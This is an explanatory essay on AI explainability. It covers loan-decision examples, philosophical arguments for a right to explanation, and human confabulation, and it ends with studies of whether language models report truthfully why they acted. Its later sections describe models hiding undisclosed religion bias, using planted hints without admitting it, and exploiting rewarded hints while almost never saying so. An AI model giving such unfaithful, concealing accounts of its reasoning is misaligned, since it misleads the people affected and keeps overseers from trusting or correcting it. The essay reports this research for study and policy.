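# Should advanced AI systems have to explain themselves, and when?

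## What does it mean for an AI to explain itself?

An AI system is explainable if people can find out why it produced a particular output or took a particular action. Most AI ethics guidelines ask for something similar. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft engineering standard, cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of guidelines called for transparency, more than called for any other principle. An explanation is information that lets a particular person understand why the system did what it did. When the system itself produces that information, usually in words, it is called a self-explanation. Chatbots readily give a fluent reason for an answer when asked, but that reason may not be the real one.

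The difficulty starts with how engineers build these systems. In an older lending program, a programmer might write a line that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of income, and anyone who reads code can find it. A neural network has no such line. Engineers set up a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve, and whatever strategy the network ends up with lies somewhere in those numbers. The developer can print out every number, but they don't correspond one by one to rules or reasons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers." Research has progressed since, but in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to read the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)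 still describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, uses a more exact philosophical definition of this opacity. A process is opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. Opacity therefore depends on who that person is and how much time they have. Today's language models are opaque to both users and engineers, and Schliesser adds that the running model seems unable to observe its own workings either.

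### Five answers to one refusal

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on personal loans. An applicant with steady pay, a new job and $20,000 of debt asks to borrow $10,000. The model estimates a 22 percent risk of default, and the bank refuses any loan with a risk above 20 percent. If the applicant asks why the loan was refused, there are at least five kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | What the applicant might hear |
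|---|---|
| The model's own words | "Your debts are too high for your income." |
| A counterfactual | "With $5,000 less debt, you would have got the loan." |
| A ranking of factors | "Your new job weighed most, then your debt, then the size of the loan." |
| An account of the internal computation | "These patterns of activity in the network, in this order, turned your file into a risk of 22 percent." |
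| A justification | "We lend only where repayment is likely, and too many borrowers at this level of risk default." |

All five could be true together. But none of them guarantees any of the others.

A model's own explanation can leave out what changed its decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave language models pairs of made-up loan applications that differed in a single respect, which in one pair was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in the first and tolerable in the second, and never gave religion as a reason. A single flipped pair could be chance, since a language model's answers vary from run to run. But over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and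 it cited religion in only about an eighth of the responses where the decision flipped. So a counterfactual explanation ("with a different sentence about religion, you would have got the loan") can be true even when the model's stated reason doesn't mention religion.

Counterfactuals are attractive because anyone who can rerun the system can check them without looking inside the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the paper that put them at the centre of this debate, also used a loan as its example. The applicant earned £30,000 and would have been approved with an income of £45,000. But several counterfactuals can be true at once, and the bank chooses which one to give the applicant. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) imagines an applicant who could have qualified either by cutting debt and raising savings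 or by finding a job that paid $500 more a week. Which option is easier depends on the applicant's circumstances, which the bank knows little about.

A correct counterfactual can also mislead. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank who learns that she would have got a loan if she'd had $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again, assuming that having more than $14,000 can't hurt and that being 34 makes no difference. Both assumptions may hold if the bank's model is simple, but a complicated model can have such an irregular boundary between acceptance and refusal that either assumption fails, and she can't tell which kind of model the bank uses. Günther and colleagues want lenders to state the limits of a counterfactual in plain language. Their sample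 card, built on German credit data, advises the applicant to save 100 marks, but warns that opening a checking account would invalidate the advice and that changing jobs might.

Rankings of factors go wrong in a different way, because they don't show which changes would reverse a decision. A popular method called SHAP takes the gap between one person's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. Suppose the average risk is 12 percent and the effects add up. An applicant's new job adds 6 points, the debt 3 and the size of the loan 1, for a risk of 22. Paying off enough debt to remove its 3 points lowers the risk to 19, and the bank approves the loan, even though debt ranked only second. For another applicant, the same factors add 9, 6 and 3 points, for a risk of 30. The ranking is the same, but removing any one factor leaves the risk at 21 or higher, which is still too high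 for approval. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) make the general point in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that these weights explain a prediction rather than a decision, which also depends on the bank's cutoff. A measured ranking also may not match what the model reports about itself. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) found that the two often disagreed for four small language models on loan and other financial data.

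The clearest mismatch between a model's explanation and its internal computation comes from simple addition. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. It used two parallel paths, one to estimate the rough size of the sum and the other to determine the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its explanation was the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. That method shows that 95 is correct, but it doesn't describe what happened inside the network.

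Tracing of this kind took hours of human effort for prompts of a few dozen words, and it captured only a fraction of the computation. Even a complete trace of a loan decision would be useless to most applicants, because it would be a very long list of activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

The bank's defence of its policy is a justification. It gives reasons why the decision was right or permissible, and those reasons need not have caused it. The British data protection regulator conflates justification with causal explanation. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* gives the primary aim of explaining an AI decision as justifying the result to the person affected, partly by showing that the organisation designed and used the system responsibly. But a bank could have excellent records of careful design and sound repayment statistics even if a sentence about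 religion tipped the decision on this particular file. A truthful explanation can also fail to justify a decision, as it would if the bank admitted that religion caused the refusal.

### Faithful and plausible

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what drove the system's behaviour, and plausible when people find it convincing. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. A model can get an answer wrong and accurately describe the bad reasoning behind it. It can also give a persuasive account that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and then the reader has no warning. Plausibility also depends on the reader. A diagnosis full of technical terms may impress a patient but strike a doctor as nonsense.

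Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations because they learn from text that people wrote, including explanations, and their developers tune them to be coherent and helpful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that the demand for friendly interfaces could make explanations more plausible but less faithful.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, rather than as reports of how the system reached its decision. This makes sense for the loan officer, who can check the file to see whether the debts really are high. It helps the applicant much less, because the applicant wants to know what decided the outcome and may spend two years acting on the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

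### Reasoning written before the answer

So far the explanation has come after the decision, but many language models now write a chain of thought, or intermediate text, before giving an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30.

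The order matters because these models generate text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. Once the model has written "13", that number can feed into the sum. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. An account that the model writes after refusing a loan may still be accurate, but it cannot have helped cause the refusal.

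A chain of thought can be written before the answer and still be unfaithful. Suppose someone slips a false hint into the triangle problem, stating that the three sides add up to 32. The model might go through Pythagoras as before, copy the 32 into its last line and never mention the hint. Barez and colleagues therefore set three conditions for faithfulness. Each step has to matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the result. The conclusion has to depend on the written reasoning and not on anything left out of it. And the text has to disclose every factor that was critical to the outcome. They add a fourth condition, that the reasoning be sound. It fits poorly with the other three, and they concede that it isn't strict, since a faithful record of bad reasoning will contain the mistakes.

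The disclosure condition is the contested one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to an earlier version of the argument, objects that any explanation in ordinary language compresses, so a chain of thought that omits an influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Barez and colleagues accept part of this, since they don't require the text to mirror every internal computation. The remaining dispute is over which omissions make an explanation unfaithful. How much an explanation can leave out depends on what someone intends to use it for. In the loan case, omitting the exact route by which the model divided debt by income is harmless, but omitting religion is not, because the applicant would have used that fact to contest the decision.

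### Who is asking

The applicant wants either to challenge the refusal or to do better next time. A counterfactual helps with doing better, provided it still holds when the applicant reapplies. To challenge the refusal, the applicant needs the real reasons and the data behind them, because the debt figure might be wrong. Neither purpose requires an explanation of the model's inner workings. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) notes that US credit law, for example, entitles a refused borrower to the specific reasons but not to such an explanation.

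The loan officer, by contrast, has to decide whether to rely on the system in the case at hand. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes what such decision-makers need as appropriate trust. An officer who finds every explanation convincing is worse off than one who gets a rough ranking of factors and a warning that the file is unusual.

A regulator checking for discrimination has to compare thousands of files, because even an honest explanation of a single refusal would not have revealed the 3.7-point gap that Arcuschin and colleagues measured. Developers need causes they can fix. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the written reasoning lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed that reasoning would look for the wrong fault.

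The accident investigator comes last and has the hardest job, because the event is over. If the bank finds that its system has wrongly refused hundreds of people, the investigator has to reconstruct what information the system received and how it used it, perhaps months later and after the model has been updated. Winfield and colleagues consider an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder essential for autonomous systems. Schliesser doubts that language models have one yet, and thinks investigators may establish that a model's output contributed to a disaster without being sure which instructions or internal states produced that output.

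Winfield and colleagues conclude that no single measure of transparency is enough. Their draft standard sets a separate 0-to-5 scale for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A bank's system could score well for one group and fail completely for another.

Expecting an AI system to explain itself therefore raises two questions. The first is whether AI systems, or the people who examine them, can produce explanations that are faithful and that the person asking can understand, and whether this gets harder as the systems become more capable than the people questioning them. The second is when an explanation should be mandatory, so that a bank, hospital or developer that can't provide one may not use the system or must undo what the system did.

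## Why would an explanation be owed, when people often cannot give one?

In 2009 Washington, D.C., adopted a scoring model called IMPACT to find its weakest teachers. The model was complicated, and its maker kept the details secret. The city used the scores to help decide whom to fire, and fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Their colleague Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

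Bax assumed that the city owed the teachers an explanation. Philosophers have defended that view in at least three ways, which differ in what kind of explanation is owed and sometimes in who is owed it.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh, who discusses the case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues from the needs of the individual. Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that a right is a limit on what decision-makers may do, and that such a limit needs a justification. It has to protect something important that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and not cost too much. The argument for a right to explanation then has four premises:

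1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to put their interests to whoever makes the rules, plan their lives around those rules, and get mistakes corrected.
2. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten that interest, and the threat is serious where people can't realistically opt out, as with courts, welfare offices and credit.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information do.
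4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Few people would dispute the first premise after reading Kafka's *The Trial*. Josef K. never learns the charge against him, so he can't answer it, and he never learns the rules, so he couldn't have followed them.

The third premise needs more defence, because a bare piece of evidence is often easier to give than an explanation and may be just as useful. Kyle Behm applied for a string of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint against the companies. No employer had explained anything, but the test score was enough for his father to act on. Vredenburgh thinks that most applicants with the same score but no lawyer for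 a father would never have complained, because they wouldn't have seen that anything was wrong. They would have needed to hear why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

Vredenburgh therefore asks for explanations in terms of rules, rather than accounts of how a computer processed one file. To contest a decision, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead, they need to know what tends to produce the result the rule rewards, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay.

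Once campaigners had publicised the rule used by Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, people could correct mistaken debt notices without finding out anything more about how the system had handled their own case. The system took a person's yearly income and assumed that it had arrived evenly through the year. If a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, the system would assign the picker $1,000 for every fortnight of the year and could treat benefits from the months without work as an overpayment.

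Vredenburgh says that a false explanation is useless or even harmful, since people who rely on it may change the wrong thing or let a bad decision stand. But to keep the cost down, Vredenburgh allows decisions to be made by a complex model and explained with a simpler set of rules that roughly reproduces its outputs. That concession weakens the argument. Suppose the simple rules agree with a bank's model on 95 loan applications out of 100. They describe the bank's lending fairly well, but for the other five applications they produce reasons that can't account for the result, and those five applicants may have the most cause to complain. Vredenburgh's partial remedy is free expert advisers, who see many cases and can spot patterns that no single applicant could. Vredenburgh would also rule out some opaque procedures when the stakes are high.

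Other philosophers doubt that the right can deliver what its supporters hope. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting an explanation call for something that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and would rather judge the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that the most popular versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to secure what matters. Robodebt counts against these arguments, since somebody had written the rule and the government could have published it from the start. The arguments are stronger for neural networks. A bank that uses one can publish its cutoff, its purpose and the data it uses, but not a strategy that the network learned and nobody at the bank has seen.

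### Trust between a company and its customers

In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2022) argue that a company takes on a duty to explain when it asks customers for consent to use their data, which customers usually give. A surgeon explains what will happen before a patient consents to an operation, but a company that trains a system on personal data can't do this properly, because it doesn't know in advance what the system will infer or how it will use what it finds. The customer's consent is therefore incomplete. Kim and Routledge hold that the company makes up for this by inviting trust, much as a person does when making a promise. Trust is reasonable only if there is evidence that the company will answer for whatever happens later, and a readiness to explain afterwards is such evidence.

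The duty to explain takes two forms. People the system has harmed or wronged can demand to know what happened and why. Customers who haven't been harmed can still ask for an update, because they must decide whether to keep trusting the company. Kim and Routledge compare these customers to a patient who should have a say when researchers want to use tissue that a surgeon removed earlier.

Their main example of the first kind is the Apple Card, which Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2019. David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs said it didn't base decisions on gender. That may have been true, but a model can disadvantage women without being given anyone's sex if it uses other data that correlates with sex. Kim and Routledge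 say that Jamie Hansson needed a specific explanation, partly because nobody can correct a wrong without knowing who is responsible, and partly because a real apology includes an explanation.

For a simple scoring formula, Kim and Routledge can say what an explanation would contain. The score is a weighted sum, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each x is a fact about the applicant and each β is its weight. A general explanation lists the largest weights, while an explanation of one decision lists the largest products of weight and fact. An applicant with an unusually short credit history would then learn that it greatly affected her score, even if the formula gives credit history only a moderate weight. Kim and Routledge accept that neural networks can't be broken down this neatly.

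This argument requires faithful explanations, because customers who believe a false one will trust the company on false evidence. It is weakest in claiming that only explanations can support trust, since an independent audit or a guarantee of compensation might also do so. Routledge has answered a related suggestion, that companies could monitor their systems for bias instead. In *AI Makes Decisions We Don't Understand. That's a Problem*, an article on the technology site Built In, he imagined a refused borrower who asks why a similar person got a loan and hears only that the company makes adjustments as it goes. He rightly called this answer "not very satisfying". But the borrower could still have good reason to trust the company if an outsider had checked its lending. A willingness to explain seems to be good evidence that a company deserves trust, but not the only evidence.

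Kim and Routledge concede that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis where an organisation may act without consent. Bail hearings are an example, since courts don't need defendants' consent to hold them.

### Power that the public can check

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that AI concentrates power, defined as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. One of the paper's starting cases is bail, where some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In the past, anyone who wanted to influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions had to go through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company that sells COMPAS can do it by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

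Lazar holds that those who govern must use power for good ends, keep within proper limits, and have the right to govern. The public can't hold them to the last two conditions without some way of telling whether they meet them. Lazar therefore sets a "publicity requirement", under which any reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether those who govern are using their power legitimately and with proper authority. To meet this requirement, those who govern must be able to explain how they make decisions.

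Lazar gives the example of a town that picks 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The town really did appoint the constable, but the passer-by has no way of knowing this. Lazar concludes that the constable therefore has no authority, rather than authority that is hard to verify.

Lazar wants an explanation of the whole decision-making system. It should show which rules the system applies, what evidence it relies on, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result. It should also identify the people responsible and trace their authority back to the public. Lazar doesn't ask for a technical account of the model's internal workings, and not everyone has to hear the explanation. An army that uses AI, for example, shouldn't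 explain its targeting to the enemy, but it should explain it to elected representatives behind closed doors.

A justification can't take the place of such an explanation. A government might show that a decision was good policy without showing how it reached the decision or whether it had any right to make it. Lazar compares a society that relies on models nobody understands to a person who makes every choice by horoscope and happens to do well. Even so, the person isn't really running their own life. The explanation therefore has to accurately describe how the institution decides, although it can leave out most of the computation.

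One objection to requiring explanations is that most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that a doctor can explain. Lazar largely accepts this for medicine, where researchers can test a treatment in trials and doctors generally want what their patients want. But if a judge denies a defendant bail because a program predicts a new offence, nobody will ever find out whether the defendant would have committed one.

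In Lazar's argument, the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community, and Lazar allows that a person who received the right decision may often have no complaint about how it was made. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a particular loan would do better to rely on Vredenburgh, or on Kim and Routledge. Lazar's argument also covers only high-stakes power that governs people. Lazar includes the large social media platforms, which police what their users may say, but a shop's product recommendations would hardly qualify.

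### People who make up their reasons

All three arguments assume that somebody could give the explanation. Psychologists have long doubted whether people can explain even their own choices.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have had any effect.

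Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour often don't observe what went on in their minds, but rely on a general theory of what would make someone behave that way. That would explain their finding that outsiders who only heard the situation described tended to give the same reasons as the people who had been in it. Explanations based on such a theory are correct when the real influence is also the obvious one, but they feel much the same to the person giving them when they are wrong.

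Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to defend choices they had never made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the 15, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only about 13 percent of those trials. The figure rose to no more than 26 percent when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Participants' reasons for the switched faces were as detailed and confident as their reasons for faces they had really chosen. One participant praised a woman's earrings, although the woman they had originally chosen wore none.

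Psychologists call this confabulation, or giving a false account of oneself without intending to deceive. These experiments involved trivial choices, and a loan officer who spends an hour on a file may well know better what mattered. But professionals can confabulate too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) quotes a researcher who says that a well-groomed applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. It also cites a review of legal psychology which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may look for a precedent to support it, and the written judgment will then contain reasons that came after the decision.

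### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that critics ask more of algorithms than anyone asks of people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it's a mistake to insist that they be more transparent.

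Despite this, Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, though they object to demands for an account of a system's internal workings. Their argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three levels of explaining behaviour. At the physical level an explanation refers to matter and forces, at the design level to parts and their functions, and at the intentional level to beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her decision, and a list of her brain states would not help. Courts and officials have always explained themselves at the intentional level, and Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms should too. For example, a car insurer could tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10 percent of her driving had been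 at night.

Zerilli and colleagues worry about what happens when regulators demand more explanation from AI systems than people can give. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, said that systems with a substantial effect on people's lives should not go into use unless they could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of their decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decision-makers in the same fields couldn't meet that standard, and that applying it to AI might deprive the public of a more accurate system.

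People may hold AI to the stricter standard because they mistakenly believe they understand how other humans make decisions, according to research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society. That would explain the double standard without justifying it.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) make a similar argument about medicine in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*. Doctors use rules of thumb and rarely reason through every possibility, and patients accept this. A diagnostic system should therefore be compared with how doctors really work, not with an ideal diagnosis with every step spelled out. Kempt and colleagues would put more weight on whether the system can be certified and whether doctors can interpret its results. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, add that nobody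 needs a theory of a surgeon's cognition before letting her operate, because we rely on exams, monitoring and the threat of losing her licence instead.

Hill rejects the second premise, which does look like the weaker one. If two shopkeepers keep equally terrible accounts, that doesn't give either of them a reason to leave the accounts as they are, and one set may be much easier to improve than the other.

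Defenders of a stricter standard for algorithms also argue that explaining a malfunction can require more than a system's apparent beliefs and goals. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both planes crashed. At the intentional level, the explanation is that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. Investigators needed the design-level explanation, which was that a single sensor on each plane had given a false reading. Similarly, if a driver has a seizure at the wheel, the police will want a doctor's report rather than the driver's reasons. But a seizure is usually easy to recognise, whereas a malfunctioning model may keep producing decisions and reasons that look normal.

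### How far the comparison holds

Human decisions are easier to question than a model's because people share a psychology. A refused borrower can imagine that the loan officer was tired or disliked their accent, and so knows roughly what to look for. People shouldn't rely on this too heavily, since hardly anyone would have guessed that position mattered in the stockings experiment. But the rules that govern human officials also draw on centuries of experience with favouritism and prejudice. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, so a plausible reason from a model deserves less benefit of the doubt than the same reason from a human official.

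People can also be cross-examined. A lawyer can ask a loan officer why another applicant with the same debts got a loan, and the officer has to reconcile the two decisions or admit a mistake. A chatbot asked the same question may simply generate another fluent answer. But models clearly have more potential for transparency than people in one respect, although Zerilli and colleagues wrote that they knew of nobody who had argued for such an advantage. Researchers can rerun a model on thousands of files with one detail changed, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with religion. A loan officer who saw the same file twice would remember it and probably guess the purpose of the test.

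Expecting more of algorithms than of people doesn't have to be prejudice against machines, because algorithms can sometimes be tested in ways people can't. If a bank can find out whether religion affected a decision by rerunning its model, the fact that people can't do the same is a poor excuse for not checking, even if the bank can't explain much else about the model.

Punishment is harder to compare. A person who decides unfairly risks dismissal or a fine. Algorithms face neither, which might be a reason to expect more openness from them. Zerilli and colleagues answer that machines don't need the threat of punishment because nobody can tempt them to misbehave. This overlooks the people around the machine. A bank's managers may be tempted to use a model that turns away awkward customers if the bank profits from it. As Lazar notes, complex systems also make it easy to hide who was responsible.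 One proposal, in an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, is that public agencies should keep to the same standard of explanation when they use AI as they did before. The agency would stay fully responsible for the decision and have to answer questions about it in ordinary language, so the threat of punishment would apply where it can have some effect.

The last difference is scale. Zerilli and colleagues deny that it justifies a special standard for machines. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and a leader who sends an army to war affects more lives than most software. They conclude that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides. This is a fair principle, and supreme courts do publish long written reasons. But the same principle supports stricter demands on many algorithms, because a single model may decide cases that thousands of clerks used to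 handle. If the gap of 3.7 percentage points that Arcuschin and colleagues measured held across a bank's lending, it would mean 37,000 extra approvals for every million applications.

Scale also makes mistakes harder to escape. Loan officers have different quirks, so an applicant whom one of them dislikes can try another bank. If every bank uses the same model, the applicant will meet the same quirk everywhere. Vredenburgh similarly argues that people need less detailed explanations of any one set of credit-scoring criteria when lenders use several.

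Lazar has the best answer to the objection that people often cannot explain their own decisions. Institutions have never depended on officials understanding their own motives. An institution can state which procedure an official followed, what evidence was in the file, how the official treated similar cases, and who had the authority to decide. A clerk with no insight into her own motives could still supply all of this, and an applicant could use it to expose a bad decision.

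The experiments on confabulation therefore undermine one kind of explanation, a sincere account of one's own motives. They make it unreasonable to demand a complete and accurate record of the thinking behind every decision, from a person or from a machine. They don't excuse a bank from explaining its rules, its evidence and its treatment of similar cases, or from checking a model's account of itself before passing it on. People can sincerely describe the appeal of a face they rejected a moment earlier, so a fluent and confident reason is not good evidence of how a decision was made, and a machine that gives one has not necessarily explained its decision.

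## Can today's models say truthfully why they did something?

One way to test a self-explanation is to see whether it helps predict what the model will do next. If a model refuses a loan and cites the applicant's debts as the reason, someone who believes the explanation should expect the model to approve a similar applicant without debts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, which were then among the most capable.

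### Predicting the next answer

In one test question, a model reads about a man in his forties with chest pain, normal blood pressure and normal cholesterol, then decides whether he has heart disease and explains its decision. The researchers pick a second patient from the same medical dataset who differs from the first in at most two respects. Another language model sees the first patient and the first answer, and predicts what the original model will decide about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanations are faithful, the predictions that use them should be right more often.

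Earlier tests of this sort often inserted random words into a question or had a language model make up the changes, which could produce patients who made no medical sense. Mayne and colleagues took both cases in each pair from real data. They used 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three were medical, three covered incomes, staff turnover and bank marketing, and one contained moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one group of pedestrians or another.

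Their measure is called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor gets 70 percent of the second answers right without the explanation and 79 percent with it. It gained 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the predictor made a net 30 percent fewer mistakes. A score of 1 would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean that predictors did better without them. The formula divides by the room for improvement because a 9-point gain removes 90 percent of the mistakes of a predictor that starts at 90 percent, but only 18 percent of the mistakes of one that starts at 50.

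Averaged over five predictors, the 18 models' scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so the most helpful explanations removed about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Scores also varied by subject, from 43 percent on the diabetes questions to 6 percent on the moral dilemmas.

Some of the shortfall arises because the models sometimes answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so nobody can predict them perfectly, however good the explanations are. The researchers collected many answers to each question and estimated that even an ideal predictor would have reached an NSG of only 78 percent for Qwen3-32B, whose actual score was 36 percent. For Gemma 3 27B, they estimated a ceiling of 91 percent, and the actual score was 35 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall for each model.

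An explanation might also help a predictor just by giving sensible reasons for the answer, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The predictors did slightly worse, even when the outside model was the stronger of the two. The drop was largest for the GPT-5 models, from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and smallest for the Gemma 3 models, from 35.0 to 33.2 percent. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. Part of this advantage may come from their chain of thought, which the outside model never saw, but the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had an advantage.

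The advantage is small, though. In every family, the outside explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Self-explanations seem to be useful mostly because they draw on general knowledge about why anyone would give such an answer, the same kind of knowledge that the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments relied on.

Some explanations also misled the predictors. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 percent led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that driving straight on would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Anyone who had believed its explanation would have expected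 it to drive straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same dilemma.

Most of the failures don't look like a model hiding a prejudice, though this one does. When models guessed people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task. But that conclusion rests on averages, which could easily hide a bias as small as the 3.7-point gap that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan approvals. The main experiments also used only questions with two possible answers and gave the models no obvious reason to hide anything.

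### Planted hints

Researchers can also introduce a cause for a model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a paper on a later, larger version of the experiment. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is candid.

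Chen and colleagues also tested training that rewards a model for exploiting hints. The models came to use the hints more, but they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Training that rewards only the final answer gives a model no particular incentive to reveal how it reached that answer.

Young gave 498 questions to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, adding hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and a third to someone who had broken into the answer key. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 70 percent of the time on average, but individual models ranged from 40 to 90 percent. The models acknowledged the stolen answer key most often, at 79 percent, and their own supposed earlier answer least often, at 36 percent.

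DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in this experiment, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, the developer may have updated the model in the meantime, and Young counted more kinds of remark as an acknowledgement. Classifying Young's 10,276 responses in a different way also raised the average from 70 to 83 percent. These figures are good evidence that models often leave out what influenced them, but they don't reliably measure exactly how often a given model does so.

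Many people never read the chain of thought, and the final answers mentioned the hint far less often. By a rough count of keywords, it came up in about 88 percent of the chains of thought but only 29 percent of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young suspects that the models suppress what they have recognised, but they may just have been brief, since the prompt asked them only to select an option.

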